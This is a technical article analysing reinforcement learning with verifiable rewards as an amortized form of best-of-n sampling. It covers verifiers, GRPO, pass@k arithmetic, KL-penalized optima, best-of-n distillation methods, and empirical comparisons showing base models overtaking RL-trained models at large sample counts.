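# Reinforcement learning against verifiers as amortized best-of-n sampling

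## Verifiers, repeated sampling and trained policies: the background

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program marks each one as passing or failing, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that passing answers become more likely. Lambert writes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use RLVR successfully and that the rest of the industry soon followed.

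A simpler way to use the same model and program is to leave the weights unchanged, ask the question many times and keep an answer that passes. Both this and training use sampling and checking to improve accuracy. Training does the sampling once, before anyone uses the model, whereas repeated sampling does it again for every question. How closely their effects match matters in practice when someone limits the number of attempts a system may make.

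### Verifiers

A verifier is an automatic check that takes a question and an output and returns pass or fail. Lambert gives two small examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box, and a line of code extracts the answer and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a Python function that computes the nth Fibonacci number, and three unit tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Neither check depends on how the model arrived at its output.

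The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote and which openly documents a training recipe. Its team trained on school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, and gave a reward of 10 for a correct output and 0 for any other. This check replaced the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is, based on people's preferences. A pass/fail check is usually less noisy than such an estimate, but it works only where someone can verify outputs objectively. Even there it tends to capture a narrow notion of quality, a limit that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses.

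Verifiers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false negatives, where a verifier rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one. The Tulu 3 team ran into false negatives when scoring competition mathematics, because models often ignored the expected answer format. Looking for the final answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised a model's reported score by up to 10 points. False positives are harder to see, because an answer match will accept the right number even when the model reached it by bad reasoning.

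### One training step

The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and the trained model, or trained policy, is the same model afterwards. The base model may already have had other post-training. DeepSeek started R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base with no supervised fine-tuning, but the Tulu 3 team started from a model that had gone through instruction and preference training.

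*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each step of R1-Zero's training samples 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 outputs in total. Rule-based checks score every output. They compare mathematics answers with the known answer, run code against test cases, and add a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

For each question, the algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each of the 16 outputs by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 outputs pass and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing output then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one output had passed, its advantage would have been +3.87 and that of the others −0.26, so training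 reinforces a passing output more strongly when fewer outputs pass.

Finally, the update changes the weights to raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower that of outputs with a negative one. Clipping limits this change by removing any gain in the training objective from raising an output's probability beyond a set factor relative to the model that produced it. A second limit is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference copy. DeepSeek refreshed this copy every 400 steps.

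This procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). That version sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a learned reward model instead of a verifier. GRPO was new in using the group's average reward as the baseline for each output. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which *Tulu 3* still used, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline.

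If all 16 outputs fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update. Learning therefore depends on questions that the current model sometimes gets right, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly treats finding rare successes as the main difficulty of RLVR.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, checking about 5.3 million outputs in total. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also grew much longer over the run, so one output from the trained model takes more computation than one from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Lambert interprets this kind of result as follows: training takes behaviours that work only occasionally in the base model and makes them robust. If that is all that happens, a user could have found the same answers by sampling the base model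 repeatedly.

### Counting attempts

The usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs passes the verifier. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. On 164 hand-written Python problems, its pass@1 was 28.8% and its pass@100 was 70.2%.

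For a single problem the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that one output passes. One output then fails with probability 1 − p, and n outputs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each output independently succeeds with probability p = 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56% with 16 outputs and 96% with 64.

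The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, with each generated from the same model and prompt without access to the others. An agent that reads the error message from one failed attempt before making the next breaks this assumption. Sampling with the randomness switched off also breaks it, because the model then repeats one output and 64 tries are no better than one. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, depends on k. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100, because a larger set of attempts gains more from variety.

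The value of p also varies greatly between problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems from their set that Codex passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The table adds the case p = 0.05.

| Chance that one output passes | 1 output | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 17% | 17% | 95% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% | 27% |

For this reason, putting a benchmark's average score into the formula is a mistake. Codex's three example problems average 36% on one output. Using 36% as p for every problem predicts 99.9% success with 16 outputs, but calculating each problem separately and then averaging gives about 68%. Similarly, Codex's average of 28.8% across the whole benchmark would imply near-certain success within 100 tries, but it reached 70.2%. Repeated sampling solves the easy problems quickly, then slows down on the hard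 ones that remain.

Chen and colleagues point out that putting an estimated p into the formula gives a biased answer even for one problem. They instead draw a larger pool of outputs, say 200, count how many pass, and compute the probability that k outputs picked from the pool without replacement include at least one that passes. If 10 of 200 pass, this gives 57.4% at k = 16, against 56.0% from the simple formula. The studies that compare trained models with their base models use the same estimator.

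The table also applies to training. If the current model passes a question 5% of the time, a group of 16 outputs has no successes 44% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.5%, this rises to 92%. GRPO with groups of 16 therefore usually learns nothing from a question at the lower rate, although a user willing to sample a few hundred times would probably solve it.

### Choosing among the outputs

Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one that a selector scores highest. The selector can be a verifier, a reward model, a majority vote over final answers, or anything else that ranks outputs. A perfect selector succeeds exactly when at least one of the n outputs is correct, so its success rate equals pass@n when the verifier makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues likewise interpret pass@k as the score of the best of k outputs, picked by an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance.

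Real selectors fall well short of this. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per problem from a version of Codex with extra training. A single output solved 37.7% of the problems, the output the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and the output selected by the unit tests solved 77.5%.

The gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often a selector picks one can widen as n grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 outputs per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. On competition mathematics, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rose from 82.9% at 100 outputs to 98.44% at 10,000. Accuracy with the better of two common selectors, majority voting and reward models, rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. When a verifier is available,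 higher coverage directly improves performance. On a set of real software bugs, with each repository's unit tests as the verifier, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

A trained model gives one output, while repeated sampling from its base model also requires a way to select among the outputs. The base model's pass@k equals the accuracy of best-of-k only for a user who can recognise a correct output, and for a mathematics question with no known answer there may be no such user. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k because it measures what a model can produce at all, whether or not anyone could identify the correct output.

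### Paying for search in advance

Amortization means doing the search once, during training, so that a single later sample can replace many. The idea predates RLVR and comes from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) studied Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Their "expert" was a tree search that simulated 10,000 games before each move, and their "apprentice" was a neural network trained to reproduce the search's distribution over moves. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original in 97% of games with the same 10,000 simulations, though each simulation took about twice as long. Doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. They call the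 repeated cycle expert iteration. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) built AlphaZero on the same loop. It lost none of 100 games to the chess engine Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Language models have a direct counterpart in *BOND*, short for Best-of-N Distillation (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024). Best-of-n takes n times as much compute as generating a single output, and *BOND* trains a model to produce in one output what best-of-n would have selected. RLVR rewards outputs that pass, with no explicit target of matching a search of a given size. The first question is whether one output from an RLVR-trained model still amounts to best-of-n from its base model, and if so, how large n is.

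People set a search budget, a declared limit on how many candidates a system may generate or submit to a check, because verifiers are imperfect and each additional candidate is another chance for a wrong output to pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) tested models on Chen and colleagues' Python problems with far more test cases, which cut the models' scores by up to 19.3% at pass@1 and up to 28.9% at pass@100.

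Suppose that a base model passes 5% of the time on some problem and the trained model 56%. One trained output is then about as likely to pass as at least one of 16 base outputs, and ten trained outputs likewise match 160 base outputs. An auditor could use 16 as a general conversion rate only if it held across problems and at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their trained versions once the number of attempts is large enough, which could not happen if the multiplier were fixed and above one.

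## What theory predicts for a policy that imitates best-of-n selection

Theory also gives no fixed number of base-model outputs that equal one trained-model output, even if training is perfect. It predicts that an ideal trained model stays ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues measured. Both conclusions come from comparing the output distribution of best-of-n sampling with the target distribution of reinforcement learning.

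### How best-of-n changes the distribution

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but the output it returns follows a new probability distribution. Take one question, and suppose for now that no two outputs get the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh output from the base model scores no higher than output y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The selector returns y when all n outputs score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. The probability of this is

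F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Sessa and colleagues write the same quantity as the base model's probability of y, times F(y)^(n−1), times a correction between 1 and n. Best-of-n therefore makes an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. The probability of a mediocre output also falls quickly as n grows. At n = 16, an output that beats half of the base model's outputs becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

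Researchers usually measure the size of this change by its KL divergence, which is the average of ln(P(y)/B(y)) over outputs y drawn from the new distribution P, where B is the base distribution. When every single output is very unlikely, the calculation is short. Describe each output by the share u of base outputs that it beats. For one base output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n outputs, it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, and since the average of ln u is −1/n, the result is

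KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base model gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though much of the earlier literature treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the good output certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

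They also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is nearly right when n²δ is far below 1. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the true value almost equals the bound because any particular long text is extremely unlikely. Their argument is reasonable for a reward model that gives each text its own score, but a verifier gives only two scores, so all passing outputs tie.

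Suppose that the selector keeps the first output that passes, or any output if none does. Best-of-n then raises the total probability of passing from p to q = 1 − (1 − p)^n, and it leaves the relative probabilities among passing outputs as they were. The KL divergence depends only on p and q:

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With p = 5% and n = 16, q is 56% and the KL divergence is about 1.0 nat, while the bound is 1.8. As n grows, the divergence levels off at ln(1/p), which is 3.0 nats here, but the bound reaches 5.9 at n = 1,000. Using the bound to estimate n from a measured KL divergence therefore gives too low a number. In this example, setting the bound equal to 1.0 nat gives about 6 samples, when the true number is 16.

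### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the distribution P that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of P from B, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Let r(y) be the reward of output y, let Z be the sum of B(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and define

P*(y) = B(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

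If we write B(y) in terms of P*(y) and substitute it into the objective, the expected reward cancels, leaving β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from P*. The first term does not depend on P, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* maximizes the objective.

*Beyond Normalization* (2026) states this solution for RLVR, where the reward is 0 or 1. Every passing output has its probability multiplied by exp(1/β), every failing output keeps its own, and dividing by Z makes the total equal 1 again. The odds of success, which are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, change by a constant factor:

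q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

A factor of 6 corresponds to β = 0.56. Weak penalties give very large factors. For example, β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which raises a pass rate of 1% to 99.6%.

On a single question, this optimum and best-of-n both move probability from failing outputs to passing ones while keeping the proportions within each group. If they have the same q, they are therefore identical, including in the share of passing outputs that are wrongly accepted. Whether real training and real filtering exploit a verifier's errors equally has to be tested by experiment.

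Best-of-n and KL-penalised training on the verifier's score differ in how much they raise the odds of passing on different questions. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the optimum of a KL-penalised problem with β = 1/(n − 1), provided that the reward is roughly the logarithm of F(y), the probability that a sample from the base policy scores no higher than y. For a pass/fail check, this reward is 0 for a passing output and ln(1 − p) for a failing one, where p is the base policy's pass rate. The gap between passing and failing is 0.01 on a question with p = 1% and 2.3 on a question with p = 90%, whereas under the verifier's score it is always 1. Best-of-n therefore raises the odds far more on easy questions. It multiplies them by 1 + x + x² + … + x^(n−1), where x = 1/(1 − p). This factor is almost exactly n when p is tiny and 2^n − 1 when p is 50%.

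### One odds factor, many sample counts

The number of base outputs that one trained output is worth on a given question follows from setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to q:

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

The table applies this formula to an ideal trained model whose odds of success are 6 times those of its base model on every question. The last column shows what best-of-6 would achieve.

| Base model, one output | Trained model, one output | Equivalent n | Base model, best-of-6 |
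|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 5.9 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 24.0% | 5.4 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 40.0% | 4.8 | 46.9% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 2.8 | 98.4% |
| 90% | 98.2% | 1.7 | 99.9999% |

One training run with one penalty is thus equivalent to nearly 6 samples on the hardest questions and fewer than 2 on the easiest. A single exchange rate N* for a whole benchmark mixes these values, so it depends on which questions the benchmark contains. The same difficulty applies to the odds shift that experiments on image models have measured directly.

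On a mixture of easy and hard questions, the number of base outputs needed to match each trained output also changes with the number of attempts. If the base model passes half of a benchmark's questions 1% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, applying the factor of 6 to the odds gives one trained output an average pass rate of 45.7%. Three base outputs reach 45.2%, so N* is 4. With ten trained outputs, the easier half is almost surely solved and nearly all further gains come from the harder half. Each trained output there matches 5.9 base outputs, so matching ten takes 59.

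For any one question, the equivalent n is the same for any number of independent attempts, k. If the odds factor is above 1, n is greater than 1 on every question, so the ideal trained model has a higher pass@k than its base model for every k. If the base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's as k grows, that is evidence that real training has lowered the pass rate on some questions.

### Training without a fixed reference

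RLVR runs often omit the KL penalty. Every distribution that always passes then earns the maximum reward, whether it spreads its probability over thousands of solutions or repeats one, so the objective doesn't favour one over another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this problem. With the penalty, the optimum approaches what the paper calls the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero. The filtered model is the base model restricted to passing outputs and rescaled, and it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that always passes.

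In either case q approaches 1 and the equivalent n grows without limit, so the equivalent n of a trained output depends on when training stops. For a question with p = 5%, the equivalent n is 16 when the trained pass rate is 56%, 45 when it is 90%, 90 when it is 99% and 135 when it is 99.9%. Estimates of n are also sensitive to small errors in q when q is near 1, since a pass rate of 98% instead of 99% lowers n from 90 to 76.

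A penalty that refers to a recent copy of the model gives a similar result. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, analyse updates that are penalised for moving away from the previous policy. Each update multiplies the current distribution by another exponential of the reward, so the exponents add up and the policy converges to the optimum of the unpenalised problem. The penalty affects only how the policy reaches that optimum, whereas a penalty towards a fixed base model changes the policy it converges to.

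DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero falls between the two, because it refreshed the reference copy every 400 steps, giving 26 periods over 10,400 steps. If each period had reached its own penalised optimum, the overall odds factor would have been the factor for one period raised to the 26th power. It is therefore hard to estimate from the penalty strength alone how many base-model samples best-of-n would need to match such a model.

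### Repeated rounds multiply

If each of n outputs is already the best of n, the best of them is the best of n² original outputs. Sessa and colleagues use the more general result that M rounds of best-of-n, each starting from a model that perfectly reproduces the previous round, are equivalent to best-of-n^M from the original model. Five rounds of best-of-8 are thus equivalent to one round of best-of-32,768.

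For a question that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts, perfect rounds would raise the pass rate as follows.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent n | Pass rate of one output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 512 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 33.6% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 96.2% |

Each round compares at most 8 candidates at a time, but the final model solves in one output problems that would otherwise take tens of thousands of attempts. Group size is therefore a poor guide to how much search a training run has amortized.

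The multiplication assumes that each round copies the best-of-8 distribution exactly, even on questions where a typical group of 8 contains no passing output. In the first round of this example, only about one group in 1,250 contains one. A real run would need either very many groups on that question or improvement that carries over from training on other questions.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove what happens when best-of-n distillation is repeated indefinitely. If each round replaces the model with its best-of-n version, the models converge to one that puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, because selection favours the highest scores in every round. If each round also blends in some of the original base model, the models can converge to a compromise between scoring well and staying close to the base model. Both limits are equilibria of a game in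 which a policy tries to outscore its opponent. Iterated distillation takes a lot of compute because it collects several samples per prompt in every round, so they developed a different algorithm to reach a similar end point.

### Methods that train for best-of-n directly

The experiments on BOND and BoNBoN, a similar method, use learned reward models on summaries and conversations. They test whether a model can learn to imitate best-of-n selection in general, but not whether it can do so when the selection uses a verifier.

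Sessa and colleagues train the policy to minimise a weighted sum of two KL divergences. One penalises the policy for missing outputs that best-of-n would return, and the other for producing outputs that best-of-n rarely returns. In news summarisation with n = 8, weighting them equally reduced both, whereas using either one alone left the other higher. They then compared models trained on a single target of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 with iterated models, which repeatedly applied best-of-2 or best-of-4 to a copy of the policy refreshed every 1,000 steps. The reward of the single-target models levelled off, sooner for smaller n. The iterated models kept improving, as theory predicts when the effective n multiplies across rounds, and earned about the same reward as the single-target models at a given KL divergence.

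Matching best-of-n in one step is difficult when n is large. The best-of-n distribution depends on F(y) raised to the power n − 1, which magnifies small errors in estimating F(y), and each training example drawn from it requires n samples. The final algorithm, J-BOND, therefore uses best-of-2 throughout. For each prompt, it draws one output from the policy and two from a slowly moving average of past policies, and it trains on the better of those two. It also gives the policy's output a reward of −ln 16 if it scores worse than both, and 0 otherwise. J-BOND uses the value −ln 16 so that a median output, which scores worse than both a quarter of the time, receives −ln 2 on average, the logarithm of its rank.

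On Google's open model Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward for a given KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method did at any of four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1. Google also used J-BOND to train released versions of Gemma. Without changes, J-BOND would transfer badly to difficult questions graded pass/fail, because it penalizes an output only for losing to both comparison outputs. At a pass rate of 5%, both comparison outputs pass on one prompt in 400 on average, so the penalty would almost never apply.

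Gui and colleagues measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its output scores at least as high as a fresh output from the base model. For best-of-n the win rate is n/(n + 1), because the fresh output is the best of n + 1 equally distributed outputs with probability 1/(n + 1). They also derive the highest win rate that any policy can achieve at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n falls short of this maximum by less than one percentage point, and the gap is largest at n = 2. This supports best-of-n as a training target, at least for rewards without ties.

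BoNBoN combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best of n outputs with a term that compares the best output with the worst. That term needs no tuning, because the mathematics of best-of-n determines how much more likely the best output should become relative to the worst. The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with one dialogue dataset and one summarisation dataset, and measured quality with an existing reward model. Fine-tuning on the best outputs alone produced only marginal gains. Methods trained on preference pairs matched BoNBoN's win rate only by changing other properties of the text, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length.

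In one comparison on dialogue, the model trained on best-of-8 data won about 85% of the time. Perfect best-of-8 would win 88.9% of the time. By the win-rate formula, 85% corresponds to best-of-5.7, so on this measure training captured most but not all of the selection effect.

### Sharpening and the coverage condition

The term "sharpening" comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), which studies how a model can improve without outside feedback. The model acts as its own judge by scoring each output with the log-probability that the base model assigns to it. The most probable complete answer is often hard to find by generating one token at a time, even though the model can easily compute the probability of any given answer. Training can therefore store the result of a search without adding any information. In RLVR, the verifier does supply outside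 information, but finding good outputs takes a similar amount of sampling.

They call a model sharpened when, for nearly all prompts, it puts nearly all its probability on the base model's most probable answer, y*. Their main algorithm samples N outputs per prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on the results. The number of samples it needs depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/B(y*), where B(y*) is the base model's probability of y*. This is the average number of base outputs needed to see y* once.

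Because the coefficient averages reciprocals, it is dominated by prompts on which the base model rarely produces the target. If the model produces the target 10% of the time on 99 prompts and once in a million attempts on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 10,000. The condition therefore requires much more than a good average success rate. Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm succeeds when N grows in proportion to the coefficient divided by the share of prompts on which failure is acceptable. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling the base model and reading its probabilities must use a number of samples that grows with the coefficient. A relaxed version, which accepts answers that are nearly the most probable, needs much less coverage.

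For a verifier, the analogous average would use the pass rate p in place of B(y*), so a question with p = 0.5% would contribute 1/p = 200. Training on questions the base model almost never solves would then take about as many samples as solving them directly, unless learning on other questions helps.

Huang and colleagues also show how such help could arise. A reinforcement learning method that explores new outputs can avoid depending on coverage if the family of possible models has a simple enough structure, because it can then infer the rewards of unseen outputs from those of outputs it has seen. In their example, each output's probability depends on a weighted sum of d known features. The number of samples the exploring method needs grows polynomially with d, while fine-tuning on selected outputs can need exponentially many. The proof requires the best answer to be more probable than every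 other by a fixed margin, and they describe the example as stylised. Still, it shows that training is not necessarily bound by the limits of sampling from the base model.

In experiments, they selected the most probable of 50 outputs and fine-tuned on the results. They report accuracy gains relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token:

| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy |
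|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, competition mathematics | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, logical deduction | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, competition mathematics | 8.9% (± 5.6) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, school mathematics | 1.8% |

These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, since the team chose pairs of models and tasks where selection already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They still show that training can build part of the gain from selection into a single set of weights. Without training, selection by probability usually stopped improving after 10 or 20 outputs and sometimes got worse, in some cases because it favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning. On most questions, almost every model produced at least one correct answer among its 50 outputs, so a better selector could have found more of them.

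### Where real training departs from the ideal

The calculations above assume that training can freely set the probability of every answer to each question, but a neural network may be unable to represent the target distribution. The theorem on fine-tuning in Huang and colleagues assumes that the network can represent the best-of-n distribution, which they call a non-trivial assumption. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that when a network cannot represent the filtered model, lowering β tends to push it towards a small number of passing outputs instead. The network's measured pass rate may then be close to 100%, and the conversion formula would give it a very large n, although it has lost most of the base model's variety.

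A model also answers every question with the same weights, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. This can raise the pass rate on questions where no training group ever succeeded, but it can also do harm. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 50% to 90% on half the questions in a benchmark and lowers it from 5% to 2% on the other half. The trained model leads by 46% to 27.5% at one attempt and still leads at three, but the base model leads by 56% to 54% at four attempts and by 82% to 67% at twenty. On the harder half, one trained output is worth only 0.4 base outputs. This effect is enough to produce a crossover of the kind Yue and colleagues found.

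Training sees rewards on only a small group of outputs per question, the setting that *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes updates from such groups as amplifying outputs that already succeed, with most of the gain coming from shifting probability among outputs the model can already produce. The ideal optimum would raise the probability of all passing outputs by the same factor, but an update cannot reinforce a solution that is missing from its group. If the model finds a question's common solution 4.9% of the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 contains the common one 55% of the time and the rare one 1.6% of the time.

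Larger groups would not remove this bias. If the policy is a table with one adjustable score per output, even an exact gradient step on the expected reward raises each passing output's score in proportion to its current probability. The common solution's score therefore rises 49 times as fast as the rare one's, and the gap between them widens with every step. Once nearly every output in a group passes, learning on that question almost stops and the rare solution stays rare.

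*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far the expected reward of one output from the trained model can fall below that of best-of-K sampling from the model that generated the training samples. If that model is also the reference model and training drives the loss to zero, the shortfall is at most β ln m times a multiplier, where m is the group size. The multiplier is at most 1 when K is below m, but it can be as high as K/(m − 1) for larger K. With groups of 16, the bound for best-of-150 may therefore be ten times as loose as the bound for best-of-15.

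## Trained models against their base models at large sample counts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. The crossover point is the number of attempts at which the base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's. An ideal trained model would have no crossover point, so a crossover suggests that real training makes some problems harder to solve. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer another explanation: over many attempts, a base model reaches right answers that its reasoning does not support.

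### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used LLaMA-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The versions trained with reinforcement learning came from SimpleRLZoo, a public project that ran GRPO on school and competition mathematics and rewarded only correct answers.

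Every model generated outputs at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per output. Base models usually get a few worked examples in the prompt, but here the base and trained models got the same prompt with no examples. Without them, base models often format their answers badly, which lowers their pass@1 and may exaggerate the trained model's lead at small sample counts. The team drew 128 outputs per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small sets from the AIME and AMC competitions.

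The base models overtook the trained ones on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, many of them in physics, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started with leads of up to nearly 30%, but their base models also eventually passed them.

The team found similar curves for code and for questions about images, where the base models had already had other post-training. One coding comparison used the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and a version of it trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. Another used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and its trained version, DeepCoder-14B. For images, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and removed multiple-choice questions from the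 tests because a model can guess the answers.

Each curve is least certain at its right-hand end. The estimator averages over possible groups of k outputs from a larger pool, but the team set the pool size equal to the largest k. At that k there is only one possible group, so the estimate is the share of problems with at least one success. One lucky output can then change the result by a whole problem, which is 3.3 points on the 30-problem AIME 2024. The gap on Minerva is far too large to come from this.

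### Problems gained and lost

A pass@k curve gives the number of problems solved but not which ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, Yue and colleagues also plotted the number of problems at each success rate. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly 0%. Training had therefore raised the success rate on some hard problems and lowered it to 0% on others, which produces a crossover.

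They also listed the problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made this comparison on a larger scale. They sorted questions into four groups by whether both models, only the trained model, only the base model or neither produced an accepted output. On mathematics they drew 8,192 outputs per question from each of the 1.5B and 7B models and 4,096 from each 14B model. On other subjects, including science, factual questions and code, they drew 2,048 or 1,024. The last two rows of the table cover mathematics only. The OLMo comparison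 used 256 outputs per question.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model (gained) | Only base model (lost) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
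| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which its developers trained for longer to widen its reach, lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained relative to its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Some of these changes are noise. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts finds a solution 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would disagree on that question nearly half the time. This noise adds equally to both columns, so if training made no difference, a question that only one model solved would be as likely to appear under "gained" as under "lost". In that case, an imbalance as large as the one in each of the first five rows would occur about one time in a hundred or less. The imbalances in the last three rows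 could easily be due to chance.

The base models also left little room for improvement on some benchmarks. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B share a 7B base model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. That base model solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems within 8,192 attempts, so neither trained model could solve more.

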